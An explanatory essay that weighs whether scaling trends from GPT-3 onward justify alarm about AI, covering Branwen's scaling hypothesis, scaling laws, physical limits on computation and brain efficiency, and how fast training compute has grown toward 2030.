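# Does extrapolating from today's AI to much larger systems justify alarm?

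## What is the argument that AI is early and alarming?

Much of the debate over the future of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on extrapolation. Researchers have measured how AI systems improve as they get larger, and some people project that improvement onto far larger systems that nobody has built yet. A well-known version of the argument dates from May 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a program that writes text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), about 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

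The essayist Gwern Branwen called GPT-3 "scary", more because of how little had gone into it than because of what it could do. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) argued that GPT-3 was small and crude compared with what engineers could already build, yet could learn new tasks from a few examples. A better program might therefore do much more, perhaps soon.

### How a language model learns

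GPT-3 is a language model. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, about 0.7 of a word on average. The model's parameters start out as random numbers, so its first predictions are useless. During training, a program feeds the model passages from a large collection, checks how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. Nobody has to label the text or explain its grammar, because the right answer is the next token in the passage. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model.

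The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of one in two has a loss of 1 bit per token. If the probability is one in ten, the loss is 3.3 bits. The loss cannot fall to zero because writers are partly unpredictable. Researchers call the part that no model can remove the irreducible loss.

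Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3, that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training compute is also often measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, and GPT-3 took 3,640 of them.

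A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, where data was not the constraint, the loss L followed the number of parameters N closely:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor cuts the loss by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%, and the 117-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should cut it by about 30%. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that halving the loss takes some ten thousand times more parameters. The relation is a straight line when plotted on axes marked in powers of ten. People who ask whether the curve is "bending" are asking whether that line has begun to flatten.

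These returns are poor, but the law became influential because it held over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a laboratory could fit it to cheap training runs and forecast an expensive one. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this as the ordinary use of such laws today, with a constant added to the formula for the loss that no amount of compute can remove. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the literature that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and those built from small models unreliable. Even a perfect fit would forecast only loss, which doesn't show what a model will be able to do.

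### What Branwen found scary

Branwen's passage on GPT-3 lists defects and then two achievements. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 in enough detail to check most of the defects, and Branwen overstates some of them.

He begins with the architecture, the arrangement of computations inside the network. OpenAI reused the design of GPT-2, a standard transformer, but changed how some layers draw on earlier text. Branwen called the design obsolete and thought that OpenAI had kept it mostly because the software already worked. An old design suggests that a newer one would perform better with the same compute, but the evidence on how much design matters is mixed. Branwen also complained that the network was shallow, with few layers, yet Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold, at a fixed number of parameters, had only a slight effect on the loss. In *Scaling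 hypothesis revisited*, his follow-up of May 2022, Branwen judged that automated searches for better architectures had been a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. That makes the old architecture a weaker reason to expect further gains, but it supports his larger view that performance depends mostly on size.

The point about size has held up best. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier language model, and it was very expensive by academic standards. But Branwen estimated that the training run cost about $5 million and used only twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. By his count, the international fusion reactor ITER had cost more than 5,000 times as much, so there was room for much larger training runs. Laboratories have since used some of that room. The largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, roughly 300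 times GPT-3's total, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Branwen next criticizes the training objective, which was only to predict the next token, reading left to right. Brown and colleagues saw the same defect. Their objective gives every token equal weight, so a stray "the" counts as much as the name on which a whole passage depends. But they expected pure prediction to run into limits as models grew, and thought developers would probably have to add something else, such as learning from human judgements or from trial and error. Branwen treats the method's crudeness only as a sign that there is room to improve, but it could also mean that the method has limits.

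GPT-3 was trained only on text, as Branwen said, with no images, sound or video. His description of the data as random dumps of web pages is a little unfair. Filtered web pages made up about 60% of the training mix, a more selective collection of linked pages another 22%, two collections of books 16%, and Wikipedia about 3%. He also called the data tiny because it would fit on a laptop, and the filtered web pages did come to only 570 gigabytes. But Brown and colleagues concede that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person will ever see. A later analysis described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* does support Branwen, finding that developers had trained GPT-3 and its contemporaries on too little data for their size.

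Branwen's last complaints are about how people got answers from the model. A language model produces only probabilities, and a separate procedure, called sampling, has to pick a token. The procedures of 2020 were rules of thumb, such as choosing only among the few most likely tokens. Bad prompts (the text that a user supplies) and the way text was split into tokens also made answers worse. For example, GPT-3 was noticeably better at adding long numbers when they were written with commas. Branwen argued that a good answer proves that a model has some knowledge, but that it may still have the knowledge when it answers badly. Later work supported this. A later revision of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer enabled large models to reason through problems with decent accuracy.

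Despite all this, GPT-3 had two achievements. One was in-context learning, which Branwen called meta-learning. GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. In one test, Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original word. GPT-3 recovered about 8% of the words with only an instruction, 45% after one worked example and 67% after a hundred. In arithmetic tests, size mattered a great deal. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly about half the time and three-digit numbers less than a tenth of the time, while GPT-3 scored 100% and 80%. Memorization does not explain the result, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

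Oddly, no model of any size could reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task on the spot or recognised one from its training, and used the term "meta-learning" for both. Branwen took the stronger reading, that the model had learned how to learn.

GPT-3's other achievement was to extend Kaplan and colleagues' trend by two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Branwen admitted that this surprised him, because he had thought the gains were already tailing off and that further growth might be hard to justify by the time models reached 100 billion parameters.

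### The scaling hypothesis

Branwen read these results as support for the scaling hypothesis, an old and unpopular idea. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once engineers have a design they can enlarge at will and apply uniformly to many problems, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger networks on varied data. The behaviour would appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. On this view, more powerful networks are weak ones scaled up, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

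He attributes a weak form to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this view, human-level AI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must invent and tune one by one, roughly as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module improves with size, and compute helps in the search for the algorithms, but researchers still have to invent them. This description comes from a rival, and DeepMind might not have agreed with it. The difference between the two forms still matters for alarm, because if the strong form is true, whoever pays for a much larger model may get new abilities that nobody designed or expected. If only the weak form is true, progress depends on inventions, and there should be few surprises before the modules are combined.

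Branwen explains why predicting text might produce intelligence by sketching how training progresses, using rough figures from his experience with smaller networks. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears every five characters or so, it needs about 5. Learning spelling and punctuation reduces that to 3 or 4, although the output is still gibberish. The model then learns associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", and its sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, compared with about 0.7 for people.

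Late in training, a language model improves slowly because its remaining errors are rare. Always choosing the right pronoun after a woman's name, instead of guessing "he" or "she" at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead lowers it even less. On this account, the last small reductions in loss require reasoning and knowledge of the world, so ability could increase greatly even when loss falls by only a few per cent at a time.

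Branwen had long found this story too neat. The necessary text might not exist, he writes, or a model might use up its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3 seemed to have had neither problem.

### The argument in five premises

Branwen never sets his case out in steps. A reconstruction needs five premises:

1. There is vast headroom, that is, a long way between present systems and the limits on what anyone could build.
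2. Developers can use that headroom soon.
3. Performance will keep improving as they use it.
4. The improvement will include powerful new abilities.
5. Those abilities will be dangerous.

All five steps have to hold, so the conclusion can be much less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. They are not really independent, since steady improvement attracts the money that makes larger systems possible. Even a one-in-three chance of great danger could justify a good deal of alarm.

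The argument depends first on there being room to spend much more on a model than GPT-3 cost. Branwen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at about $28 billion in today's money. If GPT-3 had already cost that much, a model 100 times more expensive would have cost $2.8 trillion, and probably no company or government would have paid for it. GPT-3 would then have been close to the practical limit, and its crudeness would have been a curiosity rather than a cause for alarm.

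Companies may also leave headroom unused. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones considered what might stop them from building much larger models soon after GPT-3. One possibility was that competition would erode the profits. No patent protects a trained model, so a firm that expected several rivals to build one might not spend $1 billion on its own. Jones doubted that this would matter much while so much human work remained to be automated. If he was wrong and competition did hold companies back, the danger would be decades away, leaving time to study it.

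Kaplan and colleagues themselves gave a reason to doubt that improvement would continue. They noticed that two of their formulas contradict each other at large scale, because the one for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the one for data allows. The lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, give or take a factor of ten, and they conjectured that at this point language models might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. If they were right, GPT-3 was already near the limit for its kind of system, and a model a thousand times larger would have predicted text hardly any better.

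Even if the loss does keep falling, useful abilities might not follow. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in *larger language models may disappoint you*, saying that enthusiasts expect a feasible increase in size to bring a meaningful gain in intelligence because it happened once, between GPT-2 and GPT-3. One such gain is weak evidence that another will follow. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, thought that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as smooth economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it. If nostalgebraist is right, larger models will be better at imitating text and not much else, and the case for alarm is limited to the harms that imitation can do.

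Scaling curves don't measure danger, which depends on whether somebody can and will misuse an ability, or whether the system can act harmfully by itself. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, plays Go far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it only plays board games. Language models have a much broader range of abilities, which limits the comparison, but GPT-3 also showed a gap between ability and harm. Participants in Brown and colleagues' study could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the same researchers monitored forums that discuss disinformation and fraud, they found no successful use of language models there. They judged that the threat from these low- and mid-skilled groups was not immediate, but that more reliable models could change this.

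### Two senses of "early" and two of "alarming"

Calling AI early can mean that present systems are small compared with some limit, or that a period of rapid progress has only just begun. Often only one of these is true. Airliners, for example, are very early in the first sense because they travel at about a millionth of the speed of light. But their speed has not increased much since the 1960s, so in that respect they are late in the second sense.

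Most of Branwen's list supports only the claim about limits. An old design, a small budget and text that would fit on a laptop show only that somebody could do better. To argue that somebody will, he relies on the fact that the curve had not bent and on his belief that the money was easy to get. The second point was far from settled in 2020. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, he noted that no other organisation had built a comparable model even a tenth of its size.

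"Alarming" is just as ambiguous. "Scary" describes a feeling, which probably came partly from surprise, since GPT-3 did what Branwen had half expected it not to do. Surprise is good evidence that a forecaster's expectations were wrong, but weaker evidence of danger, because a harmless invention can be just as surprising. Elsewhere in the essay, he criticises AI researchers as complacent and complains that they cannot name the achievements that "should cause alarm". There he means a judgement that a danger is serious enough to act on now, which a person can make calmly. That judgement requires a claim about harm, and neither GPT-3's defects nor its scaling curve provides one.

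## How far are present systems from the physical limits of computation?

Of the five premises, vast headroom is the easiest to put numbers on, because physics limits how much computing a joule of energy can pay for. One attempt to do so for AI as a whole is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Forethought, a research organisation, measures the room in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute has doubled. The estimate has four parts:

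| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| More efficient chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, running on sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, running on all the Sun's energy | 9 | 32 |

Forethought calls this a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The estimate also leaves out human constraints such as regulation, and progress could slow long before it reaches a physical limit.

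### Software

The software figure of five orders of magnitude comes from comparing a person's learning with the training of GPT-6, a model that did not exist when the note appeared. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. If the model's computations then turned out to be about as useful as a brain's, it would have needed 100,000 times as much training as a person does.

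The other seven orders of magnitude come from the idea that brains are far from the best possible learners. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and better teaching material could replace much of what they learn from. Brains also evolved through blind search, within the limits of biology. Davidson and Houlden, whose 2025 estimate Forethought adopts, think these factors add between 4 and 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

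These comparisons rest on estimates, not on laws of physics. The 10²⁹ figure is a guess, though not an outlandish one for the end of the decade, since it is the bottom of the range that Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* derives from projected chip supply. Models have not reached that level yet. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁸ for those of 2028. The first gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of five if a model of the 2026 size were already as capable as a person, and more than five if even a 10²⁹ model fell well short of one.

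If better algorithms cut the computation needed by 12 orders of magnitude, a model that now needs 10²⁹ FLOP to train would need only 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single one could train a system as capable as a person in under two minutes. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10¹⁷ FLOP would be enough to train a network of 100 million parameters on 170 million tokens. GPT-2 was 15 times larger than that network. Even with a reduction of nine orders of magnitude, the bottom of the range, training would take one chip a little over a day. Such algorithms may exist, but nobody has shown that they do, and the 12 orders of magnitude attributed to them are more than half of the 23 available on Earth.

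### Chips and Landauer's limit

The chip figure has a much firmer basis. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a circuit resets a bit to 0 when it might have held either 0 or 1. Two possible states of the circuit have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states to shrink overall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by getting warmer. The least energy this takes is Boltzmann's constant k, multiplied by the temperature T and the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, that is:

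k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule can therefore power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bit erasures, which Forethought rounds to 3 × 10²⁰. An arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought estimates 10 erasures per operation. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so their efficiency could improve about 3-million-fold, or by 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the limit.

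Real circuits do much more than erase 10 bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how far engineers could push CMOS, the technology used in present processors, by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A reliable switch probably needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch for each operation, and a practical processor may have to switch a hundred times as many. The wires are a bigger obstacle, because a modern chip contains kilometres of them and the charge that each millimetre holds at a given voltage has hardly changed in 15 years.

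Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range and ran a simulation that drew values from the ranges at random. Their central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, which is about 207 times as efficient as an H100 after adjusting for precision. The improvement ranges from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold within one standard deviation, and they describe the work as a first-pass attempt.

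Forethought uses this same result for the first two of its six orders of magnitude. The other four would require replacing CMOS with a technology that comes close to Landauer's limit, and no company sells one.

Reversible computing could in principle go further still, because Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, as ordinary logic does constantly. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards, so it has nothing to erase. The hardware also has to change, because an ordinary transistor turns most of its stored energy into heat whenever it discharges. A reversible circuit would move charge gradually and recover most of the energy for the next step.

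Ho and colleagues left reversible computers out of their estimate because these would require substantially different devices. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware on the forum LessWrong, listed other drawbacks in the discussion thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A reversible computer needs extra space to keep the results of intermediate steps. It is also very sensitive to noise. Ordinary circuits remove small errors at every step by erasing them, but in a reversible machine the errors build up until something corrects them, and correcting them takes energy. Cannell thinks such computers may never be practical at room temperature. Even if he is right, reversible computing means that Landauer's limit isn't an absolute ceiling on computation.

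### Energy from the Sun

The last two figures concern how much energy chips could use. Forethought estimates that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. Raising AI's share to 10 to 30% would increase its energy use by a factor of 100. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would give a 300,000-fold increase, a little over five orders of magnitude. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so collecting all of that light in space would add nine more orders of magnitude.

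Producing three thousand times today's energy would require covering a large part of the planet's surface with solar panels, and the final nine orders of magnitude would require surrounding the Sun with collectors. Forethought can include construction on this scale because it has set human constraints aside. For decisions about AI in this century, the hundredfold increase in AI's share of electricity is probably the only part of the calculation that matters.

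### What the brain shows

The human brain shows what is physically possible on about 20 watts, whereas machines at the limits derived from physics may never exist. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how fast a computer would need to be to do everything a brain does. Estimates that model the brain's mechanisms suggest that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

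Landauer's limit supports that upper figure. At body temperature, 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, so a brain that works irreversibly cannot perform vastly more than 10²¹ operations a second. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, and he warned that the science was far from settled and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

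A 20-watt brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets 5 × 10¹³ operations from each joule, only about five times Forethought's figure for today's chips. Across Carlsmith's range, the brain would be anywhere from 20 times less efficient than the chips to 500 times more efficient. So the brain is weak evidence that chips can become much more efficient.

The brain is stronger evidence about training. A brain that runs at 20 watts for a billion seconds uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Training a model with 10²⁹ FLOP at 10¹³ operations per joule would use 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours, or 500,000 times as much. This comparison somewhat favors the brain, because it leaves out the part of the work that evolution did before the person was born. Still, people do learn on this little energy, so the laws of physics allow it.

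The brain's 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule are nearly six orders of magnitude below the figure derived from Landauer's limit, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had claimed a gap of about that size. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the gap is only about one order of magnitude for a device of the brain's size. If the gap were six orders of magnitude, chips could keep improving long after they matched the brain, and AI systems that design chips might compress decades of progress into a short burst. If Cannell is right, a machine that matches the brain will have used up most of the possible improvement, and a sudden leap far beyond human ability becomes less likely.

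Cannell argued that a reliable bit needs up to one electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's minimum. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like a multiplication with 8-bit precision, and because its signal is continuous, it needs around 100,000 charged particles to be that precise. He also treated a wire as a row of computing elements, each about a nanometre long, that dissipate energy as they pass a bit along. On these assumptions, the brain needs about a watt for its wiring and up to another watt for its synapses, compared with the 10 watts he takes it to use.

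The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, replied that most of these energy demands are engineering problems. A circuit can recover part of the energy that stores a bit, so reliability need not take 50 times more energy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes at least about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's synapse uses about 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

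Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had admired Cannell's analysis, offered a prize for checking it. A commenter in the prize thread pointed out that passing one signal across a synapse takes around 10,000 molecules, plus thousands of ions that the cell must then pump back. The commenter could not see how this was close to perfect efficiency. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, since it also stores and adjusts the strength of the connection.

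The entry most damaging to Cannell's argument was a calculation that 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had given 10 as the theoretical minimum for a wire. Coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, where engineering constraints keep losses much higher, but the example shows that his figure is not a physical limit. By the time of the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, in July 2023, Gietelink Oldenziel had become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view and thought the model of wires probably invalid. He said he judged the contest as a layman, so his opinion does not settle the physics.

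The two sides were closer on present technology. Cannell estimated that the graphics processors (GPUs) used for AI in 2021 were one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit. Ege Erdil, one of the prize-winners, co-wrote the CMOS estimate, which puts the gap at just over two. The two sides disagreed mainly about what might come after CMOS.

Steven Byrnes, another winner, thought Cannell was wrong about wires but wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the error did not directly matter for the risk from AI. A comment in the prize thread gives a good reason why: if a machine matched a person while using 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the minimum wage. For a 20-watt brain and power at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is $2 an hour. Chips as efficient as the brain would be useful, but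 an AI system could compete with people without them.

### From room to growth

Even if all of these estimates are correct, a forecaster also needs a trend to predict when chips would reach them. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would take about 21 years to improve 200-fold and nearly 60 to reach the figure based on Landauer's limit. But the trend could fail long before the limit mattered.

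Knowing the limits also doesn't give engineers a way to reach them. Physicists trust Landauer's formula because it holds for any device that erases bits, but that generality also makes it no help in designing one. Forethought similarly assumes algorithms far better than the brain's in its software figure, without describing any.

Compute also doesn't translate into intelligence at a fixed rate. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is above the range Carlsmith found plausible for the brain, yet nobody could make Fugaku do what a person does. He stressed that the right software might be very hard to create, and that his estimates did not imply human-level AI any time soon. How much ability another tenfold increase in compute would add depends on scaling laws, which show diminishing returns.

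Someone who is alarmed can fairly answer that Branwen's argument could have failed at its first premise, because the physical limits might have turned out to be close. They did not, and that counts in the argument's favour.

Physical limits far above present systems are evidence that alarm is justified, but probably weak evidence. Suppose a person starts by giving the alarm a 50% chance of being justified. If it is justified, the limits must be high. If it isn't, they are still likely to be high, say with 80% probability, because young technologies usually start far below their physical limits whatever becomes of them later. Learning that the limits are high should then raise this person's estimate from 50% to about 56%. The 80% is only an illustration, and anyone who had seriously expected low limits should raise their estimate by more.

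A low ceiling might also have left reason for concern, because even if machines could only ever equal people, their owners could still run millions of them. Cannell argued for a low ceiling and still expected progress that would transform the world by about 2048. He ruled out a sudden takeoff, in which a single system improves itself by many orders of magnitude on the hardware it already has.

Branwen's argument requires far fewer than 23 orders of magnitude. Going from GPT-3 to a 10²⁹ FLOP model takes about five and a half, and more efficient CMOS chips could supply roughly two of those. Most of the rest would have to come from using more chips for longer. When a critic told Cannell that AI developers could simply make more GPUs, Cannell replied that Nvidia did not yet produce a million high-end ones a year, and that raising output even tenfold would take time. His objection concerns manufacturing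 capacity and does not depend on how far away the physical limits are.

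## How soon could much larger systems be built?

The timing of the next big increase in size depends on budgets, factories and power stations, so high physical limits don't help to predict it. In the summer of 2020, Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that at least the money was already available. He warned of a hardware overhang, in which engineers could already build far larger systems with existing machines and money but have not done so. The danger is that once somebody notices the opportunity, the systems' abilities could jump much further than anyone expects. Jones thought GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

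### Jones's argument

Jones compared the cost of GPT-3 with the budgets of large technology companies. Training used about $5 million of compute, and he guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital equipment. Any of them could put $1 billion into a model 100 times larger if its executives came to see language models as profitable. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from market.

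Compute might also get cheaper. The $5 million estimate assumes Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day if the buyer spreads the cost over a year. Gaming cards at a tenth of the price could in theory bring that down to $25. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks would keep the price higher, and he treated $25 as a floor.

He did not expect a shortage of data. Under the rule then in use, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. He also did not worry about the cost of using the finished model. At 1,000 times GPT-3's size, a page of output would cost about $2, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. He was less sure about Kaplan and colleagues' conjecture that their scaling law would fail at around 10,000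 petaflop/s-days, an amount of compute far below what companies could afford.

The remaining obstacles were in engineering and supply. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the computation needed to process a passage grew with the square of its length. Training it had taken the equivalent of 500 chips running for a year, and linking 500,000 of them would be a very different problem. Jones estimated that GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a single model 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's sales. Several companies attempting this at once could exhaust the supply. Jones conceded that each of these obstacles might take longer than months to overcome, which seems to conflict with his forecast.

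### When the larger models came

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run 100 times larger would take 3.1 × 10²⁵. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about future growth in compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 65 times GPT-3, while the magazine Asterisk estimated 60 to 150 times. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 130 times as much as GPT-3. The first hundredfold increase therefore came between two and four years after GPT-3.

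Training compute probably reached 1,000 times that of GPT-3, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in early 2025. xAI trained Grok 3, released that February, on about 100,000 H100 chips. If the chips ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed, they performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 3 came a little under five years after GPT-3, which implies that training compute grew about 4.3 times a year.

Jones was mostly right. The money existed, companies spent it, and none of the obstacles he listed stopped them. GPT-4 alone used more than 20 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues thought the scaling law might fail. But Jones's timing was off by years, partly because companies had to wait for chips and learn to link tens of thousands of them, both obstacles he had listed. A commenter on his post suggested that engineers might have to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they could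 learn to train one with a trillion.

Companies also had to want to build larger models. The same commenter asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, had not already built one. Another commenter replied that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis, and that OpenAI's competitors lacked "the courage of their convictions". Two years later, someone replied in the same discussion that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling". If this is right, much of the overhang in 2020 existed because laboratories doubted that scaling would work, and such doubt can end sooner than a shortage of chips.

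Developers of larger systems put much of the extra compute into longer training, which many people had not expected in 2020. Asterisk reported outside estimates that GPT-4 had 400 billion to 1 trillion parameters, only two to six times as many as GPT-3, but was trained on around 8 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, about 50% more than Jones had expected a run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 to need.

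Jones thought that progress beyond 1,000 times the scale of GPT-3 would depend on whether a model of that scale was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work. If it was, investment would follow until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world economy. If not, growth would slow to the pace of ordinary chip improvement. Jones left out the possibility that investors would keep paying for larger models because they expected the next ones to be worth it. Growth in training compute did not slow to that pace after early 2025.

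### Training runs in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the compute behind their leading closed models, so outsiders must infer the size of the largest runs of 2026. The forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 4,000 times GPT-3, is a calculation of what the available hardware allowed. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* speculates that flagship models might have tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026, ten times as many as their predecessors, because Google's newest chips could run models of that size. This guess about parameters doesn't establish how much compute went into training the models.

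The evidence about hardware is better. Since xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of tracking work that runs to November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. At that rate, it would spend almost $40 billion a year, about twice what Jones thought Google was spending on capital equipment in 2020.

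The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023, whereas it estimated that the computing power used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year. Both trends can continue only if the largest runs take a growing share of the world's chips. There is some room for this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined use also grew fourfold a year, they would need all of it in about two and a half to three and a half years.

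They could delay this by giving more of their own chips to a single run, but they also need those chips to serve customers. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Jones was probably right that the price of a page would not hold back larger models, but he did not foresee how many pages people would want.

### The limits up to 2030

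In its study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts, across several US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
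| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | Present network designs | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Combining them, Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 650,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 150 times the estimate for the largest models of 2026. If training compute grew fourfold each year from the 2026 estimate, it would reach that level in mid-2030.

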